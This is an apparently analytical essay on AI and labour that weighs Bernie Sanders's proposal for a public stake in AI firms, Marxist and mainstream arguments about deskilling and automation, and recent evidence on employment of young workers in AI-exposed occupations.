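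Bruenig replies that critics of state ownership switch between contradictory arguments as it suits them. Sometimes they describe the state as a greedy shareholder that will not regulate, and at other times as a clumsy planner that regulates too much because it does not care about profit. He thinks the result depends on what the officials in charge are trying to do. Norway's energy company Equinor earns large profits for the state, while Sweden's Samhall loses money pursuing other goals.

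Both complaints can be true, however, because a president might demand political favours from a company and also protect it from a rule that would cost it money. A better reply is that the conflict already exists. The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it loses money whenever it makes a profitable company less profitable. If it also owned half the shares, its part of each $100 of profit would rise from $21 to $60.50, which would make the existing temptation to go easy on the company about three times as strong.

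On this point a 5% stake may be worse than a 50% one, because it would give the government a reason to protect the companies but hardly any power to direct them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, which might explain why some executives are so open to the government taking a stake.

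### A tax or a confiscation?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that taking half of a company's stock violates this rule. Huddleston and DeHaven agree, and add that the transfer is still a taking even if it is called a tax.

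The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, defends the tax in *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. The scholars argue that Congress can likewise collect a tax in shares.

The case supports the idea that a tax need not be in cash, but it gives weaker support to the idea that Congress may tax away half of a company, along with half the votes. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law in court, and nobody can be sure who would win until judges rule on a similar law.

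### The effect on new companies

Huddleston and DeHaven also object on economic grounds. They compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996 and recall headlines that treated MySpace and Yahoo as unbeatable. A government that had invested in those companies would have backed losers and might have made it harder for better ones to replace them.

This objection is stronger against Trump's deals with individual companies than against Sanders's bill. The bill would take half of every company above the threshold, so the fund would own a stake in the next Google as well as the next Yahoo.

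The threshold creates a different problem, because a company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing while one with $201 million would have to hand over half its stock. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $2 billion and will otherwise fail. It is worth about $200 million to investors today, but would be worth only about $100 million if they knew the government would take half of any success. If the start-up cost $150 million to build, they would then not fund it.

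A tax that fell only on today's companies would not have this effect, since their founders have already done the work. Extending it to every future company would make it more like the permanent tax on capital that Albrecht criticised. The harm would then depend on how much of the profit is rent. If successful AI companies earn many times what it took to attract their investors, half of the gain would still be enough to keep people investing. But if competition keeps profits low, some companies that the public would have wanted to part-own would never be founded.

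### A state that lives off AI

Some socialists oppose the fund because they think it would tie the government to the AI companies. *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) calls it a bailout that would give Washington a direct stake in propping up inflated share prices.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose nothing if the AI bubble burst, and the ban on bailouts is clear. But people can come to depend on the fund's payouts even if the money cost them nothing. If Congress used the fund to pay for health care and AI stocks fell by half, Congress would have to find up to $175 billion a year elsewhere. The cut would come quickly because the payout is based on the fund's average value in a single year.

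That could make it awkward to slow AI down, which is one of Sanders's main aims. In September, Axios (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that he had announced a second bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. A pause would probably lower the value of AI companies, so voters who received $1,000 a year from them might be less keen on a pause than they are now.

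Norway avoids some of this by keeping two portfolios. Bruenig points out that it holds large stakes in a few companies, such as Equinor, for strategic reasons, and keeps them apart from its wealth fund, which invests widely to earn a return. He thinks Sanders's fund belongs with the strategic stakes. The fund could become more like a wealth fund by gradually selling AI shares and buying others, which would make its income steadier. But the public would lose votes with each sale, so it would have to choose between safer income and more control.

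Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about AI and democracy, share Senator Bernie Sanders's fear of concentrated power. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they do not rule out public ownership of stock in AI companies, but they think there are better ways to reach his goals.

### Who would be in control?

People on the left disagree most sharply about whether public ownership would give the public control. *Don't Just Nationalize AI* reports that the economist Cecilia Rikap, also writing in *Jacobin*, objected that ownership is not the same as control and that an American scheme would wrong the rest of the world, whose data also went into the models. Rikap calls the second problem a "nationalist trap" and wants international, democratic control through new public institutions.

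The point about other countries is hard to answer for anyone who relies on the training-data argument. A clerk in Portugal may have written some of the text that a model learned from, and may lose work to that model, but would get nothing from Sanders's fund. If everyone in the world had an equal claim, the $350 billion would come to about $43 each, or $6 on Bruenig's valuation. Sanders's supporters could rely instead on the other two arguments, which do not involve data, and say that Congress can tax only the companies within its reach. That is a fair account of what Congress can do, but the clerk would still get nothing. An international body would need the United States to agree to give up control of its most valuable companies.

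*Don't Just Nationalize AI* accepts Rikap's distinction between ownership and control. The essay calls it "pure fantasy" to assume that AI under state ownership would reflect what the public wants, and notes that Trump also wants a stake in the companies. It starts by asking who is affected by AI and how deeply, and would not leave the decisions to executives, engineers, shareholders or elected officials. It says workers whose jobs are at risk may be the largest group with an interest in the outcome.

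Sanders's bill offers little by that standard. One commissioner in seven would represent labour, and workers would not choose that person. Bruenig would probably say that elected governments already run schools, hospitals and power companies for the public without giving everyone affected a separate vote.

Giving more say to the people most affected also raises the question of how to count them. At the claims office, four clerks lost their whole salaries, while thousands of policyholders might each save a dollar or two if competitors force prices down. Counting everyone equally would favour the policyholders, but giving more weight to those who stand to lose more would favour the clerks, who might then block a change that helps far more people than it hurts.

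In any case, the commission's votes would not save those four jobs. The manager of the claims office dismissed the clerks, and the public would own no part of that office. The commission could only press the AI supplier to charge less or to build a different product.

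## The case that the design and workplace use of AI are the problem

The claims office's AI supplier could build two products. One would decide whether each claim is valid and tell a clerk what to type. The other would find the relevant policy clause, flag anything odd in the claimant's story and leave the decision to the clerk. Offices, not clerks, buy the software, so the supplier will build whichever product offices pay more for.

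If the office bought the first product, its six remaining clerks would no longer need to know much about insurance. The office could replace any of them within a week, so it might cut their pay from $50,000 to $35,000 and save another $90,000 a year. If a public fund paid every American $1,000, each clerk would still be $14,000 worse off and just as easy to replace.

Marxists and some mainstream economists both worry that employers and their suppliers design machines to suit whoever pays for them, so a government that shares out the profits afterwards would leave much of the harm in place. They disagree about what would lead to better machines, and some on the left think it is a mistake to focus on the machines.

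### Marx on machines and strikes

The chapter on machinery in Marx's *Capital Volume One*, published in 1867, argues that the machine competes with the worker. People who have spent years learning to handle a tool can sell that skill until a machine handles the tool, when they become "unsaleable, like paper money thrown out of currency by legal enactment." Economists of the time offered two consolations, that the suffering was temporary and that machines took over an industry only gradually. Marx replied that the first cancelled out the second. A gradual takeover made the misery chronic, as it did for the handloom weavers over several decades, and a rapid one hit many people at once.

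Marx also attacked the theory that a machine always frees enough money to employ the people it displaces. In his example, a carpet factory pays 100 workers £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on machinery, so none of it is left to hire anyone. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ about 16 of the 50, or fewer if the owner also had to buy materials for them to work on. Building the machinery gives other people work, but the £1,500 also has to cover the machine maker's materials and profit.

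The example leaves out customers, who might buy more carpets if the price fell. It is a good answer to the claim that new jobs must appear, but a weaker answer to Imas, who says only that they have usually appeared.

Marx also argued that machinery gave employers power over workers, calling it "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes." He quoted James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told an official inquiry into trade unions that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he brought in machine tools that a boy could supervise. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. So at least one employer bought machines because of a strike, though he might have bought them later anyway to save money.

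Marx blamed capital's use of machines rather than the machines themselves. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital" and to attack the latter. If he was right, the same machine could serve workers well under different owners.

### Who holds the knowledge

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman focused on deskilling, which means splitting skilled work into simpler tasks that cheaper workers or machines can do.

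Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, traces part of the argument to Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed an early forerunner of the computer. Babbage noticed in 1832 that an employer who gives one person a whole job has to pay for the skill its hardest part requires. Splitting the job lets the employer pay for that skill only where it is needed.

Before the claims office had AI, its ten clerks each earned $50,000. Perhaps 40% of their work was typing that other people would have done for $30,000. The manager could have put all the typing into four jobs at $30,000 and kept six skilled clerks, cutting the wage bill from $500,000 to $420,000 without any new machine. Replacing the four typists with AI rented for $60,000 would then have saved another $60,000. On these figures, $80,000 of the $140,000 gain comes from reorganising the work.

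Splitting a job also makes it easier to automate. Babbage got the idea for his calculating engine from Gaspard de Prony, a French mathematician who had divided the calculation of logarithm tables into simple steps.

Braverman saw the same approach in the work of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" around 1900. Pasquinelli sets out the three principles that Braverman found there:

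- Managers collect what the workers know and turn it into rules.
- Managers do the planning, and workers only carry it out. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote.
- Managers use their monopoly of this knowledge to control each step, for instance by giving workers written instructions for the next day's tasks.

Braverman thought office work was changing in the same way as factory work. According to The Next Layer's review of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, he described how clerical work began as a middle-class occupation and lost much of its skill as companies brought in punch-card equipment and then computers.

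Some critics accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered this objection in his introduction. A harder problem for him is that managers can use machines to deskill workers but don't always do so. In Autor and Thompson's study, accounting clerks' pay rose after computers took over their routine tasks.

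In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described two ways of automating the machine tools that cut metal parts. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. In numerical control, programmers in an office worked out the movements from a drawing. Industry chose numerical control, with a lot of money from the US Air Force. Noble argued that managers liked it partly because it moved knowledge from the machinist to the office. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, the technology writer Evgeny Morozov says Noble found that companies made this kind of choice even when it was less efficient.

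There were technical reasons too. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with shapes that were very hard to cut by hand, so a recording of a machinist was of little use for making them.

Current AI is closer to the method that lost, because it learns from examples of skilled people's work, much as the recording machine did. This hasn't given those people much control, because they usually don't own the recordings of their work.

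### The socialist case against nationalising AI

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* uses this argument against Sanders's plan for the government to take half of the big AI companies. It argues that workers' knowledge gives them bargaining power only while employers have no cheaper way to get it. Investors pay billions to make computers "know things" because employers want to save on wages. Changing who owns the shares would not change that purpose, so the essay calls for a socialist movement against AI.

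The World Socialist Web Site objects instead that the same executives would go on running the companies for profit. A government could fix that by taking over the companies completely, but this would not address the *Jacobin* essay's objection, which is to the technology, whoever is in charge.

There is some evidence that employers use AI in this way. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he described bosses using the technology as leverage to deskill workers and make their jobs less secure. But Merchant spoke to people whom AI had affected badly, so we cannot judge from their accounts how common this is.

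The essay is strongest on workers who keep their jobs, like the six clerks whose pay fell to $35,000. A dividend would not restore their ability to threaten to leave. The essay is weaker on workers as customers. A clerk who loses pay because anyone can now assess a claim may also be a tenant who could never afford a lawyer, and cheap legal knowledge would help with that. The essay also assumes that a public owner would keep selling the same product. Sanders's commission could press for a different one, but it would have only half the votes, and the change would probably reduce the fund's income.

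### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to keep the market but change what it rewards. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They compare three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the US is $79,000.

The first tool guides the work so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second suggests tests and fills in forms. This lets trained mechanics attempt harder repairs, but it also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third helps mechanics learn to service spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet. Acemoglu and colleagues think only technologies like the third, which create new tasks, are unambiguously good for workers.

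More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940, but this new work did not always go to the people who needed it. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial.

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may not buy tools that make workers more productive. The most interesting is that some workers earn rents, meaning more than they could get elsewhere, for example because a profitable product depends on what they know. The employer can gain by replacing these workers with a machine even when the machine is a waste of resources.

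Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 but could earn and produce only $40,000 in another job, and a machine can do the clerk's work for $45,000. The office saves $5,000 by buying the machine, and the clerk loses $10,000. The economy has spent $45,000 on a machine to free somebody whose work elsewhere is worth $40,000, so it is $5,000 poorer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that suggests firms aim automation at tasks like this. A tax on wages can lead to the same mistake, because the employer saves the tax by dismissing the clerk but the government loses it.

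This is close to what Marx said about strikes, although it treats the problem as a fault in the market that policy might correct.

The companies that build AI have their own reasons to favour automation. The largest ones know how to sell it to big customers, and start-ups often build what those customers or a future buyer will want. Many researchers also see building machines that outdo people at everything as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues admit they have no authoritative figures on how much AI investment goes into automation, and that tools that help workers may sometimes be less profitable.

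### Nine ways to change what gets built

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies:

- Use public money in health care and education to buy tools that support nurses and teachers. Government insurance programmes pay 43% of US health spending.
- Build up AI expertise inside government, so that agencies know what to ask for.
- Fund research on how people and AI can work together, since some combinations do worse than either would alone.
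- Offer prizes for good tools instead of paying companies to build to a fixed specification.
- Tax the hiring and training of workers at the same rate as equipment and software.
- Enforce competition law more strictly, so that start-ups depend less on the largest firms.
- Give workers and unions a say, including over limits on surveillance.
- Give people legal rights over the expertise that companies use to train AI.
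- Loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse with an AI tool may do some of what only doctors may do now.

The first policy is the most promising, because the government is already the main customer. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get American hospitals to adopt electronic records, and within a decade nearly all of them had done so, up from about 10%. But those hospitals were adopting a technology that already existed, which is easier than getting companies to invent a different one. Research grants look much weaker. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, under half a per cent of the $700 billion that investors plan to put into AI this year.

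The economist Joshua Gans thinks the idea is confused. He argues that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people also makes it worth less. Schools did the same to literacy, which was a great advantage until everyone learned to read and write, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans also sees no clear connection between the nine policies and any particular market failure.

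Gans is right about the tension, and the licensing proposal illustrates it because it would help nurses by making doctors' skills less scarce. His second criticism is too harsh on the tax proposal, which addresses a distortion that Acemoglu and colleagues describe. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, goes further than Gans and defends replacing labour outright.

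### Can people decide in advance what they want from AI?

Any plan to steer AI needs some idea of what AI should be for. The Marxist economist Aaron Benanav has proposed an economy in which firms still compete but cannot use their profits to invest. Elected boards of workers, consumers and experts would fund large projects and weigh efficiency against aims such as care, free time and sustainability. Everyone would have a basic income, so a displaced clerk would still have something to live on.

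Morozov objects in *Socialism After AI* that people find out what they value by using a technology. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of daily life, and people who use them are already changing their minds about what counts as writing or teaching. The clerks at the claims office may not know today whether they want AI to draft refusal letters. After six months, some might be glad to be rid of the task, and others might notice they no longer read the files properly. Morozov thinks more democratic procedures cannot solve this, because the technology is changing the people who would vote. He would rather see many experiments run by cities, cooperatives and political movements, such as a city model trained on public documents and governed by residents.

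Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that AI is not the only thing that changes what people want. Having a child or moving abroad does too, and his boards could revise their aims as they learned. Staff could try existing tools without permission, and a board would step in only when a project became expensive. In Benanav's example, an AI system for a school district costs 20 to 30 million points (the currency firms would use) out of the 100 million that the education sector can invest in a year. Somebody has to decide whether the system is worth giving up other projects for, and Benanav says Morozov never explains who.

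In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov answers that he never accused Benanav of fixing values permanently. He objects that values handed down by distant committees do not feel like people's own. He also suspects that firms with budgets to balance would end up treating care as one more thing to deliver efficiently.

Benanav is more persuasive about money, since there isn't enough computing power or skilled staff for a hundred experiments to all grow. But Morozov's point is useful for anyone drafting workplace rules. Clerks who have used a tool for six months know things about it that they could not have told a board beforehand, so an agreement on AI should let them reopen negotiations.

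### Chibber's dissent

The Marxist sociologist Vivek Chibber thinks the left should worry less about the technology. In *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?*, a February 2026 podcast, he says that machines have always displaced people from some jobs while helping the economy grow and create others. Unemployment has not risen over the long run. Chibber finds this idea in Marx, and Larry Liu of Morgan State University likewise reads Marx as doubting that capitalism could produce high technological unemployment, even with very advanced machines.

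Chibber argues that class power decides who gains. He says American wages rose roughly in line with productivity from about 1860 until the mid-1970s, then fell behind around when unions collapsed and employers began to pit American workers against lower-paid workers abroad. He would let firms automate and spread the cost across society through generous unemployment insurance, retraining, and free medical care and child care. Rising productivity could eventually cut the working week to 15 or 18 hours.

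Chibber accepts that work can get worse. In *How Work Got So Bad*, a later episode, he and his co-host recommend Braverman as a guide to how management reshapes jobs. But he disagrees with Marxists who think employers want control for its own sake. He argues that such employers would buy machines that did nothing except control people, and he says employers don't buy machines like that.

Acemoglu and colleagues report that hundreds of AI systems for workplace surveillance are now on sale. At the call-centre company Teleperformance in Colombia, AI analysed video from cameras in employees' homes and sent managers screenshots of people who ate at their desks or looked at their phones. Chibber could answer, probably correctly, that the company expected the cameras to pay for themselves. But managers who can watch everyone have less need to motivate people with good pay. Surveillance can therefore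 raise profits without raising output, in which case it hardly matters to the worker whether the employer wanted control or money.

Part of Chibber's case is out of date. In February he thought AI was mostly doing what computers had done before and that its progress was levelling off, but models have improved a great deal since then. That improvement doesn't undermine his argument about bargaining power, though the argument has a gap, because if AI makes workers easier to replace, it also weakens the unions he is counting on. American unions declined in the same decades that automation spread, so the history doesn't show which came first. Either could explain why labour's share of the value produced in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

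### What the screenwriters won

Workers can use a union contract to influence how an employer uses AI without owning anything. The best-known example is the three-year agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023. It let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not make them use it. Studios had to tell writers when any material they gave them came from AI. Text written by AI could not count as source material, which stopped a studio from generating a first draft and paying a writer the lower rate for a rewrite.

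These terms protected the writers' pay and their control over the work, but did not require studios to commission any particular number of scripts. Studios have made fewer series since the strike for reasons unrelated to AI, so it is hard to say how many jobs the AI clauses saved, if any.

The same limit applies at the claims office, where the staff council won a rule that only a clerk may refuse a claim. If the office refuses 2,000 claims a year and each decision takes an hour, the rule guarantees about one full-time job, and the AI could still take over the rest of the work.

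Hollywood writers also had an unusual advantage, because their union bargains with nearly all the big studios at once, and no major studio could undercut the others by ignoring the deal. Most office workers lack that kind of bargaining power. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the US belong to a union, and Chibber himself sees little reason for optimism about the labour movement.

### Do helpful tools stay helpful?

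Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will often work better as an assistant than as a replacement for workers, because it makes mistakes. A machine that works alone has to be right nearly all the time, but an assistant can be useful, as a stethoscope is, without meeting that standard. But this argument gets weaker as the models get more reliable.

Suppose the AI decides claims and a clerk checks each decision. The check is worth:

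error rate × share of errors the clerk catches × cost of an error

If a wrong decision costs the office $200 and the clerk catches 90% of the errors, checking the decisions of an AI that errs on 10% of claims saves an average of $18 per check. Each check takes twelve minutes and costs about $5 in wages, so the clerk keeps the job. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves $1.80 on average, and the office has no reason to pay for it. The break-even error rate is about 2.8%. If a wrong decision cost $5,000, as it might in a hospital, the break-even rate would be about 0.1%.

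Checking an AI's work is a fairly secure job only where mistakes are very expensive, or where a law or union contract requires a person to do it.

Something similar has already happened to taxi driving, where apps such as Uber let people drive for a living without knowing the streets. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the US rose by at least 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% of the national average to 55%. The apps helped newcomers and hurt established drivers, and driverless cars may now replace both. Chibber's example of bank tellers ends similarly. Cash machines made branches more profitable, so banks opened more of them and for a while hired more tellers, but teller employment has since fallen as customers moved to online banking.

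Some tools seem to help workers without making it easier to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Chinese delivery platform that gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot to handle phone calls to customers. Their ratings had been worse than other couriers', but they caught up and then outperformed the others, probably because they had more experience. The chatbot took over the one task they found difficult, and the couriers still had to deliver the food.

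Office work offers less protection of this kind. The energy company Schneider Electric has an AI assistant that drafts maintenance reports and has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on them. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for engineers but have no data on wages. The assistant learned from reports that engineers had written, which is very close to Taylor's first principle of collecting what workers know. Each correction an engineer makes could also help train a later version that needs fewer corrections. The legal rights over expertise that Acemoglu and colleagues propose might at least let engineers charge for their reports and corrections, if they won those rights before the company had all the examples it needed.

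## Are clerical and cognitive workers losing work?

The four clerks who lost their jobs at the claims office were a hypothetical example. Employers in the United States have so far blamed AI for few dismissals. The evidence is stronger that they have been hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do, though it is unclear how much of that is because of AI.

The national totals give little evidence either way. Unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, but Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell that month because people left the labour market. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong",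 saying that most people who want a job have one.

### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million workers.

The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It misses vacancies that are never advertised and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, which is meant to account for such losses, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The count could also be too high in places, since companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

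The monthly figures vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May, about 40% of that month's total, and 1,265 in October. Changes in AI's ability to do office work can't explain a thirtyfold drop, so the figures probably depend on a few large announcements and on what employers choose to say. Andy Challenger also notes that a company may cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not the AI does the work of the people it lays off.

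Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend, which is more than all the layoffs it has counted. But those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few claims clerks could do them.

Companies may also be waiting for a downturn to lay off workers whose jobs they can automate. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that firms have historically done this, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. If Briggs is right, a low layoff count in a growing economy is weak evidence that the jobs are safe.

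### What the payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

The study sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Its main measure uses GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model. A second measure uses data from Anthropic on how often people use Claude for those tasks.

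Overall they find no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

People aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, and there would have been 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. The difference of 21 is 19% of 110, which is the shortfall the study is known for. About half of it is jobs that have disappeared since 2022, and the rest is growth that happened only in the less exposed jobs.

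Older workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. The shortfall for young workers was 15% in the data to July 2025 and has widened since. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is updated monthly, shows the same split among customer service representatives and among software developers, with employment down for the youngest workers and up for those over about 35. Among home health aides, whose work AI can hardly do, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

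### Fewer beginners

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap came from hiring, not from separations, which include dismissals and resignations. Separation rates have dropped since 2022, and for young workers they dropped at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Suppose a claims office has 100 clerks. Ten leave each year and the office hires seven. After three years it has 91 clerks and has not dismissed anyone. The people who would have held the nine lost jobs are mostly young and have never worked there.

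The kind of AI use matters too. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automating or complementary, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues include both kinds of use and total use in one calculation.

| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

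*Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026, that goes with one standard deviation more of each kind of use. Only the first two figures for automating use and the last two for complementary use are statistically distinguishable from zero.*

This is the best reason to suspect AI. Higher interest rates or a move to remote work might reduce junior hiring, but it isn't obvious why either would do so mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. The result for automating use also holds with newer data on Claude use. But the data cover only one company's customers, whose habits may not match what employers do with AI in general.

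Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that beginners suffer most because they rely on codified knowledge, which AI is better at replacing than tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment has indeed grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The first pattern, but not the second, fades once they control for education.

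Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and young people's starting pay showed no clear link with exposure. Base salary leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Employers are also reluctant to cut wages, so they may hire fewer people before cutting pay.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings on the employment gap for young workers descriptive, and do not claim that AI causes the gap. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists several reasons for caution. The most serious is that the gap roughly halves once they take education into account.

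| Allowing for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 points |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote-work advertisements together | 8.0 points |

*How far employment growth for ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

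The figure may drop to 9.1 because something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and exposed jobs suffered because graduates do them. In that case, 9.1 is closer to the truth. Or AI may be good at what people learn in college, so that allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 17.9 is closer. The two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. But education does not explain the whole pattern, since even in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment shrank in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

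Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, when many people could do them from home. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed fifth by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had returned the two groups to about their pre-pandemic positions by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, so a return to normal cannot explain them, but something other than AI might. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, point out that similar relative declines appeared during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI.

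A weak job market is a plausible cause because it hurts people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. Many exposed jobs need a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and 22 is the age at which the study's count begins. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not need a degree.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial firms (23.1 and 21.3 points), but they differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing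 faster. Some of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The ADP firms, which tend to be large, may also be losing young workers to firms outside the sample.

Government payroll records give the study some support. Meng and Chen cite a Census Bureau working paper in which Tucker, using data by industry and state, finds a 12.4% decline for ages 22 to 24. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of that decline to monetary policy.

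The timing suggests that if AI caused any of the gap, it caused only the later part. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and non-AI factors probably explain the earlier decline.

### Studies that find little effect

Unlike the ADP study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has data on which workers use AI. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support specialists and software developers.

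They then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT came out. The difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of workers who used chatbots every day. Most users who saved time said they spent it on other tasks at work.

In Denmark, employment has also fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, one would expect the largest declines at the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

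That is a strong point against AI as the cause, at least up to December 2024, when the Danish records end. It is not decisive, because AI can also affect firms that do not adopt it. If one claims office adopts AI, cuts its price and takes customers from a rival, the rival may stop hiring. Comparing the two would then make AI look good for employment. Firms may also freeze hiring because they expect to need fewer people soon. And the Danish study covers a period when people mostly used AI through chat, before agents could carry out long tasks alone.

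A group at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, looked at the whole US economy and reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the labour market was mostly stable over 33 months. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this had begun before AI became widespread.

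Meng and Chen tested how much displacement could have gone undetected in studies like this. They start from how little people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, working Americans used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours.

An hour of work with AI therefore saves a bit over a third of an hour. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would lose about 3.5% of its jobs. Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison and found that the data were compatible with losses of up to about 3.8%. So the Budget Lab could have found no clear effect even if employers had cut jobs to match all the time AI saved.

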